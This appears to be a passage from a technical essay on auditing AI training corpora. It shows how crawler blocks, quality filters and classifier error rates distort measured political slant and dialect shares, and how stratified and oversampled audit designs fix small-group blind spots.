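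Some selection happens before filtering, because websites can tell crawlers to stay away. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked 3,668 news outlets and found that OpenAI's crawler was blocked by 58.0 per cent of neutral outlets, 19.6 per cent of left-leaning ones and 4.1 per cent of right-leaning ones. If blocked and unblocked outlets on each side publish the same number of pages on average, obeying these blocks multiplies the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning pages by 0.804 / 0.959 = 0.84. It also makes both sides a larger share of the remaining news, because so many neutral outlets are removed.

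FineWeb changed in the same direction. Between its 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of hyperpartisan right-wing text rose by about 29 per cent and the share of hyperpartisan left-wing text by about 19 per cent. These labels come from publisher ratings, so a slant classifier's errors can't explain the change. Other causes are possible, such as new partisan sites.

### When the two distortions combine

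Suppose a quality filter keeps half of A's documents and a fifth of B's, regardless of whether they are partisan. An auditor then runs the slant classifier from the two-community example, with the same error rates as before.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| B's share of the corpus | 10% | 4.3% |
| **Prevalence 5% in A and 5% in B** | | |
| True prevalence in the corpus | 5.0% | 5.0% |
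| Measured share | 6.9% | 6.3% |
| **Prevalence 5% in A and 20% in B** | | |
| True prevalence in the corpus | 6.5% | 5.6% |
| Measured share | 7.9% | 6.7% |

If a filter leaves fewer documents from the community that the classifier most often wrongly flags as partisan, the measured share of partisan text falls even when its true prevalence hasn't changed. This can make the filter seem to have removed partisan text in particular. Two corpora can also differ in how much of their text comes from that community, so an auditor who compares their measured shares may be detecting a difference in who wrote them.

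In the second case, the classifier's errors raise the count while the filter lowers the true prevalence, so the measured share after filtering (6.7 per cent) nearly equals the true prevalence before it (6.5 per cent). Correcting only for the classifier's errors would give 5.6 per cent, and correcting only for the filter would give 7.9 per cent. Both are worse estimates of the prevalence in the raw text than the uncorrected 6.7 per cent. Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, make the same point about medical studies, where analysing biases one at a time can mislead because the biases may be related or work in opposite directions.

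The correction an auditor needs depends on the question. If the question is what the corpus contains, the filter's effect is not an error and 5.6 per cent is the right answer. To find out what the web contained, the auditor must undo both the filter's effect and the classifier's errors. *Estimating uncertainty in observational studies of associations between continuous variables* follows the epidemiologist Sander Greenland's advice to undo the most recent step first, which here means correcting the classifier's errors before adjusting for the filter. Reweighting the communities first gives the same answer if error rates are equal. If they differ, as Edwards and colleagues note, the correction has to use each group's own rates.

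The filter can also change the classifier's error rates. Suppose half of B's nonpartisan pages are formal, with a false positive rate of 4 per cent, and half are informal, with a rate of 20 per cent. The average rate is 12 per cent, but it falls to 6.7 per cent if the filter keeps half of the formal pages and a tenth of the informal ones. Wettig and colleagues found that quality filters change the mix of topics and formats, so error rates measured on unfiltered text may not apply to a filtered corpus.

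### The published left-to-right ratios

Ceron and colleagues reported 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in Dolma 3. They did not adjust this ratio for classifier errors or publish false positive rates, but the rates can be calculated from their test on 1,148 left-leaning, 1,148 neutral and 627 right-leaning news articles. The classifier's true positive rate for the left-leaning label was 59 per cent, so it correctly labelled about 677 articles left-leaning. Its precision was 83 per cent, so it gave that label to about 816 articles in total. The other 139 were among the 1,775 neutral and right-leaning articles, which makes the false positive rate 7.8 per cent. The same calculation gives 5.1 per cent for the right-leaning label.

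Solving the measured-share formula for prevalence gives the adjusted count:

π = (m − f) / (t − f).

The classifier labelled 3.84 per cent of Dolma 3 left-leaning and 2.17 per cent right-leaning. Adjusting these shares for the error rates from the news test gives about −8 per cent for the left and −4 per cent for the right.

A negative prevalence is impossible, so the error rates measured on news can't be right for Dolma 3. With a false positive rate of 7.8 per cent, the classifier would label about 7.8 per cent of documents left-leaning even in a corpus with no left-leaning documents. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible estimate can arise when error rates from test data don't hold for the population being measured. The negative counts therefore can't be used to tell which way Dolma 3 leans.

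*A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) explains that the adjusted count assumes documents with the same true label look alike in the test data and the corpus. Neutral documents break this assumption. A balanced news report on a tax bill is much easier to mistake for partisan writing than a web page about cancer research. Volf and Simko found that slant classifiers' performance varies greatly across kinds of text.

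Precision transfers even less well from one corpus to another, because it also depends on how common each label is. Ceron and colleagues left out 1,511 neutral articles so that the neutral group would be no larger than the left-leaning one. If they had kept these articles, the combined precision of the left and right labels would have fallen from about 82 to 71 per cent, with no change in the classifier.

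Their second test used documents from Dolma itself. Its results imply that the classifier labelled 66 of the 81 left-leaning documents left, 10 right and 5 neutral. It labelled 57 of the 64 right-leaning ones right, 2 left and 5 neutral. The test had no neutral documents, because the researchers could not be sure that a text without a position on their eight policies was free of ideology. The missing figures are the share of neutral pages that the classifier labels left (call it a) and the share it labels right (b). If L, R and N are the true shares of left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral documents, then

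3.84% = 0.815L + 0.031R + aN

2.17% = 0.123L + 0.891R + bN.

The table solves these equations for four invented pairs of a and b.

| Neutral pages labelled left (a) | Neutral pages labelled right (b) | True left-leaning share | True right-leaning share | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4.6% | 1.8% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 4.0 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 1.5 |
| 2.5% | 0.25% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 0.9 |

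In the first two rows, the reported ratio of 1.77 understates the skew. The skew would reverse only if the classifier mistook neutral pages for left-leaning ones much more often than for right-leaning ones. Even if it never labelled a neutral page right-leaning, more than half of the documents it labelled left-leaning would have to be neutral for the two sides to be equal. The published tests give no sign of errors that lopsided, but they don't rule them out. Reading a few hundred random documents with each label would show which rows are realistic.

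The published 95 per cent interval for Dolma 3, 1.73 to 1.82, covers only sampling error and is much narrower than the range in the table. Uncertainty about a single error rate can affect the ratio more than sampling error does. The 10 left-leaning documents labelled right are 12 per cent of 81, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Across that margin, the ratio in the first row of the table ranges from 2.1 to 3.3.

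False positives may also be concentrated in a few communities. Suppose nonpartisan sermons make up 2 per cent of a corpus and the classifier labels a quarter of them right-leaning. They would add 0.5 percentage points to the right-leaning share, nearly a quarter of the 2.17 per cent measured in Dolma 3. Part of the measured political slant would then reflect how much religious writing the corpus contains.

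Differences between corpora are just as sensitive to classifier errors. RefinedWeb's right-leaning share is 0.79 points lower than Dolma 3's. The classifier would produce this gap on its own if it mislabelled about 0.8 per cent more of Dolma 3's neutral pages as right-leaning than of RefinedWeb's.

A count of documents by news outlet, which uses human labels for each outlet's leaning, gives some support for the direction of the skew. The count leans left in both RefinedWeb and Dolma 3. But these outlets supply less than 2 per cent of each corpus, and the intervals for this count also assume that the labels are correct.

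All these ratios describe filtered corpora. If the filters had kept left-leaning pages 1.5 times as often as right-leaning ones, a true ratio of 1.77 in Dolma 3 would correspond to 1.18 in the raw crawl. Ceron and colleagues argue that curation largely preserves a corpus's political orientation, because the balance of opinion on the eight policies is very similar across the four corpora (r = 0.96 on average). But the study didn't compare them with an unfiltered crawl, and the corpora could all have shifted in the same direction if their filters favour the same kinds of pages. The same model also labelled the opinions in all four corpora, so any errors it repeated would make them look more alike.

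## Why random audit samples miss errors concentrated in small groups

To correct a corpus's measured composition, an auditor needs the classifier's error rates. The auditor can estimate them by having people label a random sample of documents and comparing their labels with the classifier's. This works well for the corpus as a whole but badly for a small group, because the sample contains so few of that group's documents.

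### How many documents the sample contains

The standard dialect classifier labels about 0.12 per cent of documents in Dolma and RefinedWeb as African American Language (AAL). A random sample of 1,000 documents from such a corpus contains 1.2 of these on average. Thirty per cent of such samples contain none (0.9988^1,000), and 88 per cent contain two or fewer.

If a random sample contains only two documents from a small group and the filter gets both right, the auditor has learned very little, because a filter that errs on 78 per cent of the group's documents would still get two right about 5 per cent of the time. For larger samples, statisticians use the "rule of three": if *n* documents show no errors, the error rate is probably below 3/*n*. Even if the filter makes no errors on 30 documents, its error rate for the group could still be as high as 10 per cent. *Who Is the Regression About?*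 (Farahat, 2026) uses this limit to avoid treating a group as error-free just because a small sample showed no errors.

To estimate an error rate *e* to within a margin *d*, with 95 per cent confidence, an auditor needs

n = 1.96² × e(1 − e) / d²

documents from the group. The result is largest when *e* is 50 per cent, so an auditor who doesn't know the rate in advance should plan for that. A margin of 5 percentage points then takes 385 documents.

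| Random documents labelled | Expected number from the group | Margin of error for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2 | too few to calculate |
| 10,000 | 12 | 28 points |
| 100,000 | 120 | 9 points |
| 320,000 | 384 | 5 points |

The overall accuracy figure would not reveal these errors either. If the error rate in this group is 60 per cent instead of 5, accuracy across the corpus falls by only 0.0012 × 55 = 0.066 percentage points. With 1,000 labelled documents and an accuracy of about 95 per cent, the margin of error is 1.4 points, about 20 times as large. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) describes the same problem in medicine, where good average results hid performance differences of up to 20 per cent on clinically important subsets of patients. Often no one had identified these subsets,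 so their results had not been calculated separately.

### Comparing groups and finding misses

Auditors usually want to know whether a classifier does worse on one group than on another. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for this. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap *g* between error rates e₁ and e₂, the sample size is

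n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [e₁(1 − e₁)/p + e₂(1 − e₂)/(1 − p)] / g²,

where *p* is the first group's share of the sample. Suppose the error rate is 15 per cent for a group that makes up 0.12 per cent of the corpus and 5 per cent for everyone else. A random sample would need about 83,000 documents, of which only 100 would come from the group. An auditor who could choose how many to take from each side would need about 260 in total.

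Estimating a true positive rate takes more labels, because only documents that have the property count towards it. If 5 per cent of the group's documents argue for a political side, finding 385 such documents requires labelling 7,700 of the group's documents, which takes 6.4 million random draws.

Some samples are too small to show any disparity, however extreme. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates these limits for classifiers that accept or reject people. When a classifier rejects 90 per cent of the population, an auditor needs at least 35 members of a group, all of them rejected, to show that it disadvantages the group. Several quality filters have this rejection rate, since they keep only the top tenth of pages. If a group wrote 0.12 per cent of the crawl, an auditor would need to draw about 29,000 random documents to expect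 35 from that group, even if the filter rejects everything the group writes. The paper also criticises a fairness measure that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. By that measure, a gap of 55 points in this group would count as 0.07 points.

Farahat's data show how a random sample can leave out errors in a small group. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and missed 55 per cent of those that employers had marked remote. In the tenth of postings where remote work was rarest, it missed 44 of the 60 marked remote. A random sample of 250 postings would contain about 18 misses, but on average only 0.3 from that tenth. Reading only the postings the model had labelled remote would not have revealed the problem, because about 95 per cent of those were remote according to their text.

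### When a small group changes the total

Errors in a small group barely change the measured share of documents with a common property, but they can make up most of the measured share when the property is rare. In this invented example, a group makes up 1 per cent of 100,000 documents. None of its documents has the property, but the classifier flags 30 per cent of them. Among the other documents, the classifier's true positive rate is 80 per cent and its false positive rate is 0.1 per cent. The columns differ only in how common the property is outside the group.

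| | Prevalence of 0.5% | Prevalence of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags outside the group | 396 | 15,840 |
| False flags outside the group | 99 | 79 |
| False flags in the group | 300 | 300 |
| Group's share of all flags | 38% | 1.8% |

For the rare property, the classifier flags 0.79 per cent of the corpus, although the true prevalence is 0.50 per cent. Without the group's false flags, the measured share would be almost exactly right. The classifier is 99.5 per cent accurate, the same as a classifier that flagged nothing. A random audit sample of 1,000 documents would contain about four false positives, three of them from the group. The auditor would probably not see a pattern in three documents, especially without knowing who wrote them.

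In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the same arithmetic at Pinterest, where they estimate what share of views goes to rule-breaking content. If that share is 0.1 per cent, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent makes about half of all detections false. They also warn against measuring error rates on convenient labelled examples, because the rates may differ for the content that people see most.

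AAL is too rare for errors on it to explain the political slant that Ceron and colleagues measured in Dolma 3, where the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was 1.77. Suppose AAL makes up 0.12 per cent of Dolma 3, as it does in the original Dolma, and the classifier put every AAL document on the wrong political side. If all its other labels were right, the true ratio would still be between 1.63 and 1.94. Errors on a larger group, such as writers of sermons, could shift the ratio further.

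Claims about the group itself can still be wrong, even though the group is small. In the invented example, an auditor who reported results by group would say that 30 per cent of the group's documents have a property, when none of them do.

### Documents the audit never samples

An auditor who samples only the finished corpus can find bad pages that a filter kept, but not good pages that it removed. Dodge and colleagues could measure what C4's blocklist had removed only because they rebuilt the corpus without the blocklist. Labelling every document in the finished C4 would not reveal that the blocklist had removed more than a third of the documents labelled AAL.

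Filtering also makes the surviving AAL documents harder to find. In FineWeb-Edu, where the AAL share is 0.0009 per cent, a random sample of a million documents would contain about nine labelled AAL. Finding 385 would take about 43 million draws.

The audit itself may also filter the text. Ceron and colleagues removed documents that scored 0.7 or less for English before classifying political slant, which reduced their Dolma 3 sample from 500,000 documents to 473,837. If AAL made up 0.12 per cent of the original sample, it would account for about 600 documents. Even if the language filter removed all 600, they would make up only about 2 per cent of the 26,163 documents lost.

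Such a filter may remove the texts on which a classifier errs most. In the earlier invented example, a classifier erred on 60 per cent of 200 texts written heavily in AAL and 15 per cent of 800 written lightly in it, or 24 per cent overall. If the language filter drops half of the heavy texts and 5 per cent of the light ones, the error rate among the remaining texts is about 20 per cent. Labelling more of those texts would not correct the difference.

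How serious this is depends on the identifier and the kind of text. On its own, langid.py classified a fifth of the most recognisable AAL tweets as non-English. When Blodgett and colleagues combined it with their dialect model, the two together recognised 99.5 per cent of these tweets as English, so the loss was avoidable.

*Dolma* (2024) reports a more reassuring result from running its fastText language filter on the International Corpus of English, a collection of spoken and written English from nine countries. The filter kept every document at a cutoff of 0.5 and a majority even at 0.9. Whole documents give a language filter much more evidence than tweets do, so this test is the better guide to ordinary web pages. But it covers national varieties rather than AAL, and a stricter cutoff such as 0.7 could still remove some English.

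Singh and colleagues advise auditors who can't sample the whole target population to limit their conclusions to the population they did sample. An audit of slant would then describe "documents in the finished corpus that fastText scores above 0.7 for English" rather than the broader "training data".

### Why the interval stays narrow

A 95 per cent confidence interval normally covers only sampling error, which arises because different random samples contain different documents. Systematic error, such as a classifier's tendency to flag one community's everyday expressions, would recur in every sample.

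*What is a protest anyway?* (2025) sets out the usual calculation for a share measured by a language model. The estimate *m* is the average of the model's labels, and the interval is

m ± 1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/N),

where *N* is the number of documents. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the labels are right. The next table applies it to the rare property above, where the classifier flags 0.79 per cent of documents but the true prevalence is 0.50 per cent. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error.

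| Documents classified | 95% interval | Classifier's bias, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.24% to 1.34% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.62% to 0.97% | 3.4 |
| 500,000 | 0.77% to 0.82% | 24 |

Only the smallest sample's interval contains the true value, because the bias stays at 0.3 percentage points while the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*.

Ceron and colleagues used a bootstrap, which draws documents repeatedly from the sample, with replacement, and recalculates the ratio each time. They did this 10,000 times for each corpus. Every document keeps its label in every draw, so a mislabelled document is mislabelled each time. The two counts alone are enough to reproduce the result. The classifier labelled 18,196 documents left-leaning and 10,260 right-leaning, and

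1.77 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/18,196 + 1/10,260))

gives 1.73 to 1.82, the published interval. The classifier's error rates don't enter the calculation.

Farahat tested such intervals on job postings that a language model had labelled as remote or not. The remote jobs that the model missed paid more than those it identified, so its labels understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40 per cent. Farahat drew 200 samples of 35,618 postings each, the size of the full dataset, and none of the intervals contained the true gap. With samples of 10,000 postings, fewer than a tenth did. Intervals calculated from the employers' own labels contained it about 95 per cent of the time at every sample size.

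Biased selection has the same effect as biased labels. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares surveys of American adults' first Covid-19 vaccinations with official figures. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 percentage points, and its intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. A Facebook survey with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 points too high by May 2021, yet its margin of error was too small to see on a graph. Statisticians call this the "big data paradox". *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports it again in a poll on the 2024 American election, where states with larger samples had larger errors in predicting Donald Trump's vote share. An audit that drops a community's pages before sampling has a similar problem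 to the Facebook survey.

### Whether a large random sample is enough

A large enough random sample does solve the problem for the corpus total. If every document could have been chosen and people label the sampled documents correctly, the error rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate in the corpus, even if the sample contains no documents from a particular small group. Random sampling also needs no list of groups, so it covers communities the auditor has never heard of. Bradley and colleagues likewise argue that a simple random sample would have controlled the error in the surveys they studied.

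Estimating a rate across the whole corpus takes a manageable number of human labels, about 19,000 to measure the rare property's prevalence of 0.50 per cent to within 0.1 percentage points. But only 23 of those documents would come from a group that makes up 0.12 per cent of the corpus. Estimating that group's error rate would require labelling 320,000 documents. At two minutes each, that would take over 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work for one person, and almost all of that time would be spent on documents from outside the group. The auditor would also have to recognise the group's documents in the sample, which dialect classifiers do unreliably.

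A language model could label 320,000 pages cheaply, but if it mislabels the group's writing in the same way as the classifier, comparing the two won't reveal the errors. Checking the model against a modest set of human labels may not reveal them either. TeBlunthuis and colleagues call the practice of reporting precision and recall without correcting for errors a "transparency ritual". *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that language models labelling online conversations created a false pattern of escalation because addressing someone as "you" affected the labels. The models' overall agreement with human labels did not reveal the bias, and correcting for their measured error rates did not remove it.

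## Stratified and oversampled audits

An auditor can divide the corpus into non-overlapping parts, called strata, and choose how many documents to draw from each. Drawing more from a stratum than its share of the corpus is called oversampling, and it makes small groups easier to study. For a group that makes up 0.12 per cent of a corpus, oversampling can cut the number of labels needed from about 320,000 under random sampling to 385.

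### How a stratified audit works

The auditor first defines the strata using information available for every document before labeling, such as its source, its dialect score, the output of the classifier under audit, or whether a filter kept or removed it. Strata can combine these, as in "removed pages with a high AAL score". The auditor can include removed pages only if the developer saved them or reruns the pipeline.

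The strata have to stay fixed once labelling starts, because an auditor who redraws them afterwards may draw a boundary around errors that clustered by chance. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) sets the same condition for a method that combines strata with a classifier's output.

Next, the auditor draws a set number of random documents from each stratum and shuffles them together. Annotators label them without seeing the classifier's output, which could sway them. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) audited 1,000 scientific papers that AI software had classified, and its reviewer saw the source text but not the software's labels or reasons. After the audit, the study multiplied one of its automated counts by 0.415. A single multiplier is safe for the total, but it would distort comparisons between groups if the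 software's error rates differed between them.

Finally, each labelled document gets a weight equal to the inverse of its chance of selection. If the auditor draws 333 documents from a stratum of 100,000, each one stands for about 300. The estimated error rate for the corpus is

ê = Σ (N_h / N) × ê_h,

where N is the number of documents in the corpus, N_h is the number in stratum *h*, and ê_h is the error rate among the documents labelled in that stratum. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give the variance of this estimate as

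Var(ê) = Σ (N_h / N)² × (1 − n_h / N_h) × S_h² / n_h,

where n_h is the number of labels in the stratum and S_h² is the variance within it. For an error rate e_h, S_h² is very close to e_h(1 − e_h). The standard error is the square root of the variance.

The factor (1 − n_h / N_h) matters only when the auditor labels much of a stratum. It falls to zero when the auditor labels all of it, because no sampling error remains. *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the usual factor makes an estimate look too certain when annotators make mistakes. Suppose annotators read all 1,000 documents in a stratum, of which 400 have some property. They find 90 per cent of these and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the rest. Even after adjusting for these error rates, the estimated prevalence has a standard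 error of 0.9 percentage points under the paper's formula, whereas the usual factor would make it zero.

### Dividing 1,000 labels

In this invented example, a corpus of 100 million documents has three strata. General pages make up 98 per cent of the corpus, and the classifier mislabels 5 per cent of them. Pages in Indian English make up 1.9 per cent, and it mislabels 20 per cent of them. Pages in AAL make up 0.1 per cent, and it mislabels 40 per cent of them. The overall error rate is 5.3 per cent.

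Neyman allocation minimises the variance of the estimate for the whole corpus by making the number of labels in each stratum *h* proportional to N_h × S_h, where N_h is the stratum's size and S_h is the standard deviation within it. Larger and more varied strata therefore get more labels. If a label in stratum *h* costs c_h, the best number is proportional to N_h × S_h / √c_h. A stratum whose annotators cost four times as much would then get half as many labels relative to the others.

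The table compares four ways to spend 1,000 labels. The last three columns give standard errors in percentage points.

| Labels (general, Indian English, AAL) | Whole corpus | Indian English | AAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random (about 980, 19, 1) | 0.71 | 9.2 | too few labels |
| Neyman (964, 34, 2) | 0.70 | 6.9 | too few labels |
| Equal (about 333 each) | 1.17 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Compromise (600, 200, 200) | 0.87 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

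Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate for the whole corpus, but it is nearly useless for measuring the AAL error rate because AAL gets only two labels. The equal split measures that rate well but makes the estimate for the whole corpus less precise, because two-thirds of the labels go to 2 per cent of the documents.

Dobi and colleagues, who measure rule-breaking content at Pinterest, track this loss with the effective sample size,

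(Σa)² / Σa²,

where *a* is the weight of each labelled document. For the equal split it is about 347, so for the whole corpus the 1,000 labels are worth roughly 347 random ones.

The auditor therefore has to decide what to measure before choosing a design. If the only goal is to measure the gap between AAL and general pages, the best split is about 690 AAL pages, 310 general pages and no Indian English pages. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) proves a related result for forecasting models. If the developer multiplies the importance of rare cases by the ratio of common cases to rare ones, the best design moves from sampling each kind in proportion to its size towards sampling both equally.

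An auditor with several aims can look for a design acceptable for all of them, such as the compromise in the table. *Towards Efficient Disaster Response via Cost-effective Unbiased Class Rate Estimation* (2024) estimates how common several classes are, and it rejects any division into strata that would give one of the classes a larger sampling error than simple random sampling would.

Weights let an auditor answer questions that come up after the sample is drawn. Dobi and colleagues use one daily sample to estimate prevalence by country, by age of content and by part of the site. These estimates are valid for any segment, but precise only if the sample contains enough content from that segment.

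### Cheap scores first, expert labels second

Dividing the corpus by dialect barely improved the estimate for the whole corpus. Dividing it by the classifier's own output can help much more.

The slant audit by Ceron and colleagues labelled 3.84 per cent of Dolma 3 left-leaning and 2.17 per cent right-leaning. If 80 per cent of the documents labelled left-leaning were truly left-leaning, along with 5 per cent of those labelled right-leaning and 1 per cent of those labelled neutral, the true left-leaning share would be 4.1 per cent. A random sample of 1,000 documents would estimate that share with a standard error of 0.63 points. Neyman allocation would take 135 documents labelled left, 42 labelled right and 823 labelled neutral, which would lower the standard error to 0.36 points. A random sample would need about 3,060 labels to be as precise. Most of the labels still go to neutral documents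 because they make up 94 per cent of the corpus, so even a low rate of misses among them affects the total.

This is two-phase sampling, in which a classifier first scores many documents and people then label a few that the auditor selects using those scores. If 0.1 per cent of documents have an AAL label, finding 333 of them means running a dialect classifier on about 333,000 documents, which costs far less than having people read them. *Efficient Estimation and Evaluation of Prediction Rules in Semi-Supervised Settings* (2020) describes the same approach for medical records, where experts can often name a simple filter that picks out patients more likely to have a condition.

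Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested stratified audit designs on 1.7 million news comments people had already labelled for toxicity. They built a keyword filter that was nearly 95 per cent accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments. They used a language model to score the comments the filter had let through, sorted those comments into strata by score, and estimated how many toxic ones the filter had missed. The best designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling.

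They repeated the exercise with personal attacks in six Reddit forums, including r/politics, labelling 50 comments from each of eight score bands in each forum. By their calculations, stratified sampling would need 15 to 42 per cent fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision, even though the scoring model was trained on a different forum.

Wei and colleagues point out that the scoring model can be inaccurate or unfair without biasing the result. If the model gives harmless AAL comments high scores, they go into the wrong stratum. People still decide whether each comment is toxic, though, and the weights correct for the uneven selection, so the only harm is wasted labels.

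A stratified audit can also oversample passages that a classifier is likely to have missed. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) had several AI models vote on passages from company filings. The first 200 passages chosen for human labelling were 120 of the 223 that the models classed as positive, 21 of the 37 near misses, which had at least one positive vote but too few to pass, and 59 of the 1,740 with no positive votes. A near miss was about 17 times as likely to be checked as a passage with no positive votes. The audit later added 800 passages, drawn at random within 150 cells defined by the models' verdict, the period, the type of filing and the industry. These passages included 250 of the 2,929 positives and 550 of the other 23,150 passages.

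Dobi and colleagues use no fixed strata and give each item its own chance of selection instead. In production, this chance is proportional to

views × (risk score + ε),

where ε is a small positive number. Without ε, an item with a risk score of zero could never enter the sample, and no weight could make up for its absence. The same would be true of an audit that drew only from documents with a high dialect score. Dobi and colleagues also test their labelling model on a subsample from the same design, so that its measured error rates apply to the content they are counting.

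When chances of selection vary this much, a document that was unlikely to be selected can get a weight large enough to dominate the estimate. To reduce this problem, *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights in the sample instead of the known population size. This makes the estimate slightly biased but more stable.

Oversampling fails when violations are rare enough. Meta's *Prevalence*, a page on how the company measures rule-breaking content, gives the example of sampling Facebook Groups more heavily than the main feed if people see more violations in Groups. Meta still often finds too few cases of the rarest violations to estimate their prevalence, so it reports only an upper limit.

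### Adapting the sample as labels come in

Neyman allocation requires the variance within each stratum, which the auditor doesn't know before labelling. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) compared it with sampling in proportion to stratum size on several image datasets. Neyman allocation gave a large gain on one dataset. It made little difference on another because the strata had similar variances, and on a third, poor variance estimates resulted in too few labels from a high-variance stratum.

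The usual solution is a pilot, in which the auditor labels a few documents from each stratum and uses the results to allocate the remaining labels. But if a stratum's error rate is 5 per cent, a pilot of ten documents has a 60 per cent chance of containing no errors. The estimated variance is then zero, and the stratum gets no more labels. Wei and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative case to each stratum's pilot.

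Adaptive sampling updates the allocation after every label. One more label in stratum *h* lowers the variance by an amount proportional to

N_h² S_h² / (n_h(n_h + 1)),

so the next label should go wherever this is largest. The method of Morikawa and colleagues replaces the unknown S_h² with a random draw from the values that the labels so far make plausible. A stratum with few labels has a wide range of plausible values, so it sometimes gets a high draw and another label. In a test on the same collection of news comments that Wei and colleagues used, the method's error stayed within about 8 per cent of the best possible allocation's. Simpler methods that relied on small pilots could be more than ten times worse.

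This method aims for the best estimate of the whole corpus, so it would still sample about two AAL documents in the example above. Mehrotra and colleagues instead direct labels towards the groups on which a language model errs most. Their groups are made up of annotators, but the method could also use groups of writers. It starts with a random batch, trains a model to predict error size from people's demographics, and then favours groups with large predicted errors. Everyone keeps some chance of selection, and weights correct for the unequal chances.

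The table shows results for GPT-5.2 with 200 human labels. Errors are in percentage points.

| | Random sampling | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| **Politeness** | | |
| Labels from people aged 50 and over | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Error for people aged 50 and over | 13.6 | 11.2 |
| Average error for all age groups | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| **Offensiveness** | | |
| Labels from people aged 50 and over | 21.6 | 25.8 |
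| Error for people aged 50 and over | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Average error for all age groups | 3.9 | 6.0 |

Adaptive sampling helped the oldest group a little but made the average worse. On the offensiveness task, it also collected fewer labels from Black annotators than random sampling did (6.8 against 9.0). An auditor who knows which group matters would do better to set that group's number of labels directly. For example, an equal split between the three age groups would have given the oldest about 67 labels. In simulations, the adaptive method was most useful for groups that made up less than 10 per cent of the data and had error rates at least 20 points higher than those of other groups.

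### Audits that oversampled by dialect or community

The human check in *Data Caricatures* is an oversampled audit of a pretraining corpus. To get more texts with high AAL scores, the researchers fixed the share of the sample drawn from each score band. They took three-quarters of the texts from filtered C4 and a quarter from the version without the blocklist. The table compares the sample with the documents in filtered C4 that scored at least 0.5.

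| AAL score | Share of documents | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 70% | 10% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 21% | 15% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 7% | 30% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 1.5% | 35% |
| 0.9 and above | 0.2% | 10% |

The researchers weighted each band by its size in the overall results. This raised the estimated share of texts with AAL features from about 34 per cent to 42 per cent, because the lowest band had the highest share. Weighting also reduced precision. The roughly 105 texts from the lowest band carry 70 per cent of the total weight, so the 1,054 texts have an effective sample size of only about 200.

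The sample included only documents that scored 0.5 or higher. A document can be labelled AAL with a lower score, because AAL only has to be the most likely of four categories, and by the paper's counts 79 per cent of the documents labelled AAL in C4 scored below 0.5. The check therefore can't show how many of those documents contain AAL, or how much AAL the classifier missed.

To check their language identifier, Blodgett and colleagues labelled 200 tweets from their general sample, 200 with high AAL scores and 200 with high white-aligned scores. They set aside five unusable tweets, and all the others were English. Finding no errors in about 200 tweets means that the share of non-English tweets in each set is probably below 1.5 per cent, which supports the identifier's precision for both dialects. They then estimated its recall by assuming that every high-scoring tweet was English, which the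 sample made reasonable.

*NaijaHate* (2024), a study of hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, oversampled tweets by the community they mention. The researchers took up to four tweets for each pairing of a community's name with a hateful word, plus some tweets containing words that combine the two. They also took 50 random tweets mentioning each community, so that a classifier would not learn to treat the name itself as a sign of hate. This gave 1,607 tweets for training. The researchers evaluated their classifiers on a separate random sample of tweets, because a set collected through hateful words would have misrepresented their performance on ordinary tweets.

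The Dolma test by Ceron and colleagues oversampled political text but included no neutral documents, so its results cannot be reweighted to estimate error rates for the whole corpus. An audit comparing political communities would need strata such as party forums, religious sites and regional news, and would need to sample documents that the classifier had labelled left, right and neutral from each.

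### Oversampling with poor group labels

The earlier example of an equal split holds only if every page in the AAL stratum is really AAL. Among the C4 texts that the usual dialect classifier scored highest, its precision was 23 per cent. At that rate, 333 flagged documents would contain about 77 with AAL features, and the standard error for the AAL error rate would rise from 2.7 to 5.6 points. An auditor would have to read about 1,450 flagged documents to find 333 that are really AAL.

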